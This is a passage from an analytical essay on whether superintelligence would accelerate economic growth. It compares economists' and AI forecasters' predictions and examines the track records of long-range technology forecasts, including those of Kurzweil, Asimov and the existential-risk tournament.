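
Another reading is that the acceleration is so far narrow, in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, and has not reached the broad capabilities that most businesses need. METR's finding is consistent with this, since it concerns well-specified tasks. If so, companies couldn't close the gap by reorganising, because they would need a different kind of progress in AI. On the weak-links view, even broadly capable AI would raise total output slowly while some essential tasks still needed people.

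Some of the benefit may also be missing from the statistics. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which people valued AI chatbots at far more than the companies earned from them, and output figures leave out most of that extra value. This omission could hide a modest improvement in people's lives, but a tenfold acceleration in medicine, energy and manufacturing would be much harder to miss, because people would see the new treatments, power stations and factories.

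## What do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

In a survey that ended in February 2026, the typical economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, both in the rest of this decade and in the late 2040s. Nine months later, an AI forecasting group said that machines would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027. Both forecasts could come true, because economic output and AI capability are different things, but the people who made them expect very different futures.

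### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The survey opened in October 2025 and took people eight hours on average. It described three levels of AI capability in 2030 and asked how likely each was to be the closest match:

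- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or even days and write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory.

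AI counted as having an ability only if it could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% probability, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

The next table shows each group's average probability of moderate or rapid progress and its median forecasts of annual US growth. Karger and colleagues combine the company employees and policy researchers into one group, "AI experts".

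| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth in 2045–49 | Growth in 2025–29 if progress is rapid | Growth in 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5% is higher than most other forecasts. Of nine forecasts from government agencies, banks and others for 2025–29, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%. The two available for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%. Growth under rapid progress would leave the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than the economists otherwise expect. But none of these medians is close to 30% a year.

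A median forecast may not reflect a small chance of extreme growth. Someone who sees a 90% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of 30% growth has a median forecast of 2% but a mean forecast of 4.8%. Karger and colleagues therefore also asked forecasters for the growth rate that had only a 10% chance of being exceeded. For the late 2040s, assuming rapid progress, the median answer was 7.0% among economists and 9.3% among AI experts. Some AI experts gave figures well above 10%.

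The results also depend on who took part. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, but only 147 finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group of especially well-known economists. The economists' results are weighted by experience and location, but that can't correct for opinions about AI that made some people keener than others to spend eight hours on the subject.

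### How close is rapid progress to superintelligence?

The rapid scenario requires less than superintelligence in some fields, since a Pulitzer-quality book only matches the best human authors. In research it comes close to superintelligence, because doing years of work in months is roughly the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires for a century of progress in a decade. Respondents judged which description fitted best, so a world with full superintelligence in 2030 would also count as rapid.

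The growth forecasts for 2025–29 are of little use for judging such a world, because they mostly cover years before AI would reach the abilities described for 2030. The forecasts for 2045–49 are much more useful, because by then AI would have had about 15 years to improve and spread after surpassing people at most tasks. The median economist still expects growth of only 3.5% for those years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes the economists' reasons. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected an ageing population, trade wars or falling immigration to offset part of the gain, or thought that power plants, data centres and robot factories would take too long to build. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because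 none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these problems.

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. They used a variance decomposition, which divides the spread of the forecasts among its possible causes. In the table, for example, economists and AI experts gave almost the same probability to moderate or rapid progress, but their growth forecasts under rapid progress differ by 1.8 percentage points. By contrast, the economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that growth forecasts differ mainly because people disagree about how capable AI will become.

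I would be cautious about that conclusion for one reason: the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2045–49.

Suppose two economists agree on how capable AI will be in 2030, but one expects it to level off then and the other expects superintelligence by 2035. Their growth forecasts will differ because they disagree about AI after 2030, but the difference will look like a disagreement about economics.

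### When forecasters expect superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts AI capability rather than growth. Its November 2026 update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gives dates for two milestones. The first, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", arrives roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. The second, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence. They put the chance that it arrives before 2028 at 35–65%.

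The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

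They then extended several trends. If AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, keeps improving at the recent pace, it reaches the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending the trend in employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and a later date if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

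Most of these methods depend on data from the same company over roughly the same year, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if their data were independent. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's overall pace is 1.3 times its earlier pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, the same as the figure for May, and most of the surprise that led to the update would disappear.

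*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel has also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly shift the date of a milestone.

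### Forecasts of explosive growth

Forecasts of very fast economic growth come mostly from people who model what would happen if AI could do nearly all work. Karger and colleagues review several estimates by economists, including Daron Acemoglu, Anton Korinek, and Ege Erdil with Tamay Besiroglu. The table compares these estimates with the survey and with forecasts by Jones and Tonetti, Hanson and the blog Bayesian Investor.

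| Forecaster | Assumption about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Realistic adoption in the near term | Adds 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth |
| Economists in the survey | Rapid progress by 2030 | 3.5% growth a year in 2045–49 |
| AI experts in the survey | Rapid progress by 2030 | 5.3% growth a year in 2045–49 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines everywhere improve as fast as computers | Nearly 10% growth a year by 2040 |
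| Korinek | AGI | Productivity growth that could exceed 18% a year |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes sooner than Jones expects | At least 30% growth a year by 2040 |
| Hanson | Machine intelligence | 45% growth a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can broadly replace human labour | About a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 |

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as growth about ten times as fast as today's, or roughly 30% a year for the world. Their estimate is conditional on AI that can replace human labour, and they say regulation and physical limits, among other obstacles, could prevent such growth.

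In most of the table's forecasts, the more human work AI replaces, the faster the economy grows. The economists in the survey are the exception, because they were asked to assume AI that surpasses people at most tasks, yet their forecast is still closer to Acemoglu's than to Korinek's.

### What interest rates suggest

Financial markets offer another kind of forecast. Basil Halperin, one of the survey's authors, argued with Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish in 2023 that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be much higher if investors expected explosive growth. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. The same is true of people who expect AI to kill them. Less saving and more borrowing both push interest rates up. In the standard textbook model,

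real interest rate = ρ + θg

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, then growth of 1.5% a year gives a real interest rate of 2.5%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. In early 2023 the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate below 2%, so investors as a whole were evidently not counting on explosive growth.

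But low interest rates are compatible with a substantial chance of it. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that they will be enormously rich in 30 years. If they are, a bond that pays them $100 then will be worth almost nothing to them, so they will pay about 20% less for it today. Over 30 years, that discount raises the annual interest rate by only about 0.7 percentage points. Even a 50% chance would raise it by only 2.3 points. Inflation policy or government borrowing can move real rates by a percentage point or two, so it would be hard to tell from rates that investors had become more worried or hopeful about AI.

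The argument also assumes that most people would share in the growth. In Korinek's model, wages collapse while productivity soars, unless governments redistribute income. Workers who expected that would save more, which would push interest rates down. Investors may also be wrong. Anyone who thinks so could bet against long-term bonds, but might wait years to profit. Higher rates would be ambiguous evidence too, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push rates up whether or not the data centres eventually transform the economy.

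### Different histories, different dates

Forecasters also base their forecasts on different periods of history. Many economists use the record of developed economies, in which electricity and computers never produced sustained growth of 10% a year. Roodman uses 12,000 years of world output, over which growth has sped up enormously. Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on the past year or so of AI progress. None of these is obviously the right basis for a forecast. The record of developed economies includes no machine that could do research by itself, the older output figures are unreliable, and a year is a very short period for projecting a trend.

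Forecasts also depend on when they were made. In August 2025, shortly before the survey began, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that its host recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but they were already shortening again by the time he published it.

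The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how quickly this can happen. In spring 2026, its founder Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed. The sharp revision came in November. Forecasts that move this far in three months could also move back, although *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most recent forecasts had been too slow.

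The survey closed nine months before METR published its estimate, so its respondents might now think rapid progress much more likely. But an economist who became certain of rapid progress, and who otherwise agreed with the median, would raise her growth forecast for the late 2040s only from 2.5% to 3.5%, still far from explosive growth. To forecast much faster growth, she would also have to change her mind about how AI affects the economy.

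Forecasters can agree about test scores but disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. A forecaster who expects AGI to arrive late can still expect it to bring very fast growth. Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away, but he is also one of the economists who think that, once it exists, it has about an even chance of causing explosive growth this century.

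### Superintelligence soon and 3% growth

A forecaster can also expect superintelligence soon without expecting high average growth over the period in which it arrives. Suppose an economist expects superintelligence in December 2027 and US growth averaging 3% a year from 2025 to 2029. Both forecasts would be right if superintelligence arrived on that date and the economy grew by 2.4% in each of the first three years, 3% in 2028 and 5% in 2029. Most of the period would have passed before superintelligence could affect growth.

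She could also expect growth of about 3% a year for the following 20 years. On Jones and Tonetti's main assumption, even infinitely productive thinking would raise total output by just under 20% if people still did everything else. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 0.9 percentage points a year, which would raise annual growth from, say, 2% to 2.9%.

This position is harder to defend when machines can also do physical work. If they become infinitely productive at 95% of all work, output rises 3.6-fold under the same assumption, and growth averages more than 8% a year over the 20 years. To keep her forecast at 3%, the economist has to explain why machines that could do nearly all work would not do it.

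The most common argument against very fast growth is that adoption would be slow. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. But people had to plan and carry out that reorganisation, whereas superintelligent AI could do much of the planning itself, and new companies could use it from the start without changing old habits. Laws, scarce materials and customers who prefer human service could still slow growth. These obstacles are good reasons to doubt growth of 30% a year, but they would have to be very strong to hold it near 3% for two decades.

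The rapid scenario in the survey already includes robots that can work in any home or factory. The economists who forecast 3.5% growth for the late 2040s therefore need an explanation such as slow adoption, which would have to account for a delay of at least 15 years.

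## How well have such long-range forecasts done?

Nobody can yet score today's forecasts of superintelligence or explosive growth, but older forecasts of accelerating change can now be checked. Kurzweil's are especially useful because he gave dates. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made hundreds of separate predictions about the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and several people have since graded those for 2009 and 2019.

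### Grading Kurzweil

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009. Of the 147 he counted, he judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. Counting those 12 as correct, he gave himself a success rate of 86%.

To get independent grades, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI predictions, split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) and asked volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Nine volunteers produced 531 ratings. The rules, which Armstrong published in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, allowed predictions to come true as late as 2011. Volunteers had to consider what a reader in 1999 would have understood and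 whether believing the prediction would have left that reader better off. They were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated the same predictions but could choose which ones to work on.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 new volunteers and 105 statements about 2019.

| Graders | Year predicted | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
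|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | About a quarter | About two-thirds |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because some predictions were partly correct or impossible to decide.)

Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. Most of these statements were specific enough that a random guess would almost never have been right, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison for a score of 42%. Kurzweil's 20-year forecasts did clearly worse than his ten-year ones.

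One of Kurzweil's predictions shows how much the grade depends on wording. He wrote that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to sleeves and a range of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He argued that a phone is a personal computer and that "commonly" doesn't mean "always". Both points are fair, but a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in the shirt. Someone who invested in computerised clothing in 1999 because of this prediction would probably have lost money.

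The other prediction was that "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Kurzweil therefore scores 50% if the halves count as separate predictions, but zero if they count as one. The half he got right required no foresight, because local roads were already conventional.

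### Wrong date or wrong direction?

Kurzweil thinks critics make too much of dates. He had predicted that the best supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. The fastest machine in 2010 ran at about an eighth of that speed, but IBM was already building one that would reach the target and planned to start it up in 2012. He makes the same point about his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in conversation. Kurzweil says that if one passes in 2033, he will lose the bet but his vision of the future will have been essentially correct, because his critics expected it to take centuries or never happen.

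That's reasonable when the question is whether something will happen at all, but it is a weaker defence of a claim about speed. Computing power that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold in a decade, while computing power that doubles every two years grows 32-fold. Someone who predicted doubling every year when it actually took two would eventually see every milestone reached, but would have been badly wrong about the pace of change.

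Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 came true in about 2019. He may have been ten years early throughout, in which case his predictions for 2019 should come true in 2029. Or change may have gone at half the speed he expected, which would delay them until 2039. Only the second explanation would count against his growth rates, and one decade of late predictions isn't enough to distinguish the two. A prediction can also come true late for unrelated reasons. Kurzweil expected most teaching to happen at a distance by 2019, but the large shift to remote teaching came in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools.

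His forecasts of longer life have a more serious problem, because they were wrong about the direction of change as well as its timing. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. The software engineer Dan Luu, who has graded the records of a dozen or so forecasters, points out that the gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, so the goal was 13 years away instead of 10. He had predicted that the yearly gains would grow, but they shrank, and US life expectancy barely changed between 2010 and 2019.

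The economy is a less clear case. The New Atlantis, discussing a *Forbes* writer's review of the predictions for 2009, singled out the prediction that faster computing would have brought "continued economic expansion". In 2009 the United States was in its worst recession since the 1930s, but its economy was still larger than in 1999, so a lenient grader could count the prediction as correct.

### What older forecasts can teach

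Kurzweil is one forecaster with one theory, so his record is weak evidence about long-range forecasting in general. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for a broader record and mostly found reasons why it is hard to get one. He quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which is easy to check and was about 4% too high. He also quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which is hard to check because it didn't define "reliable". Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, so a forecaster who got half of them right could have been well calibrated or very overconfident. There was usually no simple rival method to compare them with, such as extending the existing trend. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but found it hard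 to learn from for some of the same reasons.

His colleague Holden Karnofsky was more positive. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), he paid the consultancy Arb Research to find and score predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for correct predictions. The table covers predictions about events at least 30 years ahead. Predictions were classed as "hard" if they went beyond the trends of the time or were oddly detailed.

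| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Hard ones right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 10 of 21 |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 14 of 24 |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 1 of 17 |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition being planned. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky puts Asimov's success rate at 44% if unclear cases are left out, or 35% if they count as failures. He considers Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and concludes that a thoughtful person can say something useful about the distant future.

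Luu disagrees. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He gave Kurzweil 7%, based on a Wikipedia list of predictions that an admirer had cited as evidence for the 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as having done better, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 50%. He admits that choosing them from memory could introduce bias.

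Hit rates can't settle this dispute. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% because Caplan mostly makes cautious bets against other people's bold claims. That score doesn't make Caplan a better guide to future technology than Asimov. Careful graders have also given Kurzweil's predictions scores from 7% to 42%, though on somewhat different lists, so the gap between Asimov's 44% and Dixon's 10% may reflect the grader as much as the forecaster.

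Luu's explanation of why the futurists failed is more useful than his percentages. He found that the worst forecasters applied one big idea to everything, while the better ones knew a particular field in detail. Kurzweil projected that computer performance would grow at an increasing rate by extending its past curve, which showed no sign of a coming slowdown. According to Luu, chip engineers at the time already expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and undergraduates were learning this in class.

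### A fairer test

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of Muehlhauser's problems by asking for probabilities in advance and then waiting for the outcomes. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely countries were to openly become nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely borders were to change. The next table counts a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%, and compares the results with always predicting no change.

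| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Borders | 90% | 89% | 85% |

The scores are high mostly because the forecast events rarely happened, so the probabilities are more informative. At 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did declare itself a nuclear power and 9% to the rest. Other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. So the specialists did know something about events that far ahead, although they had spent only about a minute on each country. Specialists in borders had no such advantage, giving 37% to the changes that happened, compared with 41% from other forecasters.

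Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance. They attribute whatever success they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". An intelligence explosion would be a period of fast, disruptive change.

### Too early and too late about AI

The largest test of forecasts about AI so far, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields, made forecasts about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

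| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These four events were closely related, and anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to miss all four. The misses were therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the events had been unrelated, the combination would have had a 1-in-32,000 chance by the superforecasters' numbers and a 1-in-500 chance by the experts'.

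The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply biased towards predicting slow progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

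AI has also arrived later than forecast, and so have its effects. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed to study how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought ten researchers could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer, but computers took more than 60 years to use language well. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined this proposal and four other well-known predictions, and judged the proposal badly wrong.

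More recently, many people expected self-driving trucks to put drivers out of work within a few years. To counter such expectations, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to check them every January for 32 years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) gives the imminent loss of truck-driving jobs as an example of the expectations he disputed. Almost nine years after he made the list, people still drive most trucks.

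In the recent cases, progress came sooner than forecast on tests that a computer can take, and later than forecast on things that companies have to build, license and sell. One reader of Armstrong's results saw a similar split in Kurzweil's predictions, with those about software doing better than those about hardware and biology. This fits the argument that physical and social bottlenecks hold back the effects of faster thinking. The Dartmouth proposal is an exception, because its predictions were about software and were decades too early.

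### When past accuracy helps least

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about long-term risks, so we can't use that accuracy to decide whom to believe about the rest of the century. The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts spent four months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuasive ones, but neither group changed the other's views much.

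A short record can still show that a forecaster is overconfident, or is always too early about a certain kind of technology. It can also rule out a specific curve, as happened with the exponential version of Modis's milestone forecast. But questions that all resolve within the same three years cover only those three years, however many there are, and most of them concern a world that still works roughly as it did when the forecasters answered.

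Past forecasting records help least in judging a forecast that the world will stop working as it has. For example, imagine that one forecaster puts the chance of a sudden break in economic growth at 1% each year, and another puts it at 10%. Tetlock's main scoring rule squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the break came, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. After nine years without a break, the first forecaster's total is 0.0009 and the second's is 0.09, a hundred times worse. If the break comes in the tenth year, the totals become 0.98 and 0.90, and the second forecaster has the better score.

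The hundredfold lead always overstated the evidence for the first forecaster's view. Nine quiet years in a row had a 91% chance if the first forecaster was right and a 39% chance if the second was, so they favored the first view by a factor of only 2.4.

In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, proliferation specialists in 1997 put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because there was no war, but with the same knowledge and reasoning they would have scored worse if there had been one. Tetlock and colleagues also suspect that their best forecasters were the most exposed to a sudden change, because their estimates came closest to assuming that risks stay constant over time.

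A good record can just as easily mislead people who expect acceleration. Von Foerster's population formula still had an excellent record in 1990, long after the growth rate it depended on had begun to fall.

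## How can so sweeping a claim be tested?

The claim that superintelligence will make change exponentially faster is too vague to test as it stands. Two people could live through the same 30 years and disagree about whether it had come true. Kurzweil, its best-known supporter, was reluctant to turn his ideas into forecasts of economic growth in *The Singularity Is Near*, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. To test the claim, someone has to decide what to measure, which earlier pace to compare it with, how much faster change must be, by what date, and on what condition.

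### Three questions that somebody could score

The claim applies only if superintelligence exists, so testing it requires a way to decide when that happens. The criterion must not include speed, or the claim of acceleration would be true by definition. Suppose the organisers of a forecasting tournament appoint 15 specialists now, including known sceptics, and draw up 100 hard intellectual tasks from many fields. Superintelligence would count as having arrived on the day at least ten of the specialists agree that one AI system does much better work than the best human experts on at least 95 of the tasks, however long the system takes. If that hasn't happened by the end of 2040, the organisers would cancel the forecasting questions.

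For AI capability, a question written by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute can serve as a template. It asks whether "effective compute" will grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute counts gains from both larger computers and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. To fit six years of growth into two, effective compute would have to grow as much each year as it used to in three. If it used to grow tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold.

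The fixed baseline doesn't suit a claim about superintelligence, because AI progress could triple in speed years before superintelligence arrives. Comparing with the years just before arrival comes closer to what superintelligence adds:

> In the three years after arrival, will there be a 12-month period in which the effective compute of the best AI systems grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the 36 months before arrival?

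The weak point is the measure, because no single test can compare models of very different ability. METR's definition therefore relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who judge how economically valuable the models are. METR also saw signs that its participants understood the question differently.

For economic output, the period matters most. In the third quarter of 2020, US output grew at an annual rate of more than 30%, because businesses were reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns. A five-year period and a comparison with the previous record avoid counting such a rebound. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 2.5% a year, which adds 13% in five years. A threshold of 10% a year is four times as fast and adds 61%:

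> In any calendar year from the fifth to the tenth after superintelligence arrives, will inflation-adjusted US output be at least 61% above the highest annual figure from five or more years earlier?

Steady growth of 10% a year would be enough to answer yes. If "exponentially faster" means that the growth rate itself keeps rising, a yes would also require output to grow at a higher rate in the second five years than in the first.

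For biology, the two intervals must be equally long, because short intervals make evolution look fast. The measurements also have to start before superintelligence arrives. Suppose biologists choose 100 wild species at random from those that breed at least once a year, and sequence the DNA of 500 individuals of each species every year from 2027. Stored specimens could cover earlier years. After a correction for sampling error, they could answer this question:

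> In the median species, will the frequencies of genetic variants change at least three times as much in the ten years after superintelligence arrives as in the ten years before?

Using the median species prevents a few gene drives or population crashes from determining the answer. The answer will very probably be no, even if superintelligence transforms medicine, because safety trials take a long time and people have reason to alter few species. Amodei's forecast of a compressed century needs a separate question, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration will approve 500 new drugs in one year, about ten times the recent number.

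A yes to any of these questions wouldn't prove that superintelligence was the cause. Enormous investment in chips and power stations could produce superintelligence and also raise growth directly. Forecasters could also answer the same questions for a world where superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2040. The difference between their two sets of answers would show how much they expect superintelligence to matter, though that difference would still include the effect of the investment.

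### A chain of probabilities

The economic question depends on several steps happening in turn. The table gives two sets of probabilities for these steps, which are illustrations and not anyone's forecasts. Each figure is the probability of a step if the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives by 2040 | 90% | 40% |
| AI progress becomes at least three times as fast | 90% | 50% |
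| Research in most other fields becomes at least three times as fast | 80% | 30% |
| US output grows by at least 10% a year for five years | 70% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 0.6% |

The claim that superintelligence *would* have this effect does not depend on the first step. Without that step, the probability is 50% for the optimist and 1.5% for the sceptic.

The optimist's answer is about 76 times the sceptic's, and the last step contributes most to the gap. If the sceptic adopted the optimist's 70% for that step alone, her answer would rise sevenfold, to 4.2%. Adopting the optimist's number for any other single step would raise her original answer less than threefold. With these inputs, they would learn more from studying factories, regulation and demand than from arguing about when superintelligence will arrive.

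A long chain of steps can make a claim look less likely than it is if people judge each step separately and forget that the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that machines can replace people at nearly everything. If they can, each of four steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Judged separately, each step has a 26% chance, and multiplying the four together gives 0.5%. The correct answer is 13%, because there is a 20% chance that all four steps are likely.

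A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. The sceptic sees a 34% chance that superintelligence arrives but at least one of the next two steps fails. In that case, superintelligence might still raise growth by running huge numbers of robots with existing technology. If she gives this a 2% chance of happening in that case, her total more than doubles, from 0.6% to 1.3%.

### Which results would change forecasters' minds?

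In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about the second step. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both groups then said how various test results would change their answers.

The most useful result would be AI outperforming human researchers by 2027 at open-ended research projects that take people a month. The experts' median would then be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%, so most of the disagreement would disappear. Neither group would learn much if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, because many of them already expected that.

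A reader who starts near the superforecasters' 8% should therefore roughly double that estimate if AI succeeds at month-long projects, while one who starts at 20% has little reason to change theirs. Failure should also affect the estimate. If a superforecaster thinks success by 2027 has a 30% chance and would raise her estimate from 8% to 18%, then to be consistent she has to lower it to about 4% if AI fails.

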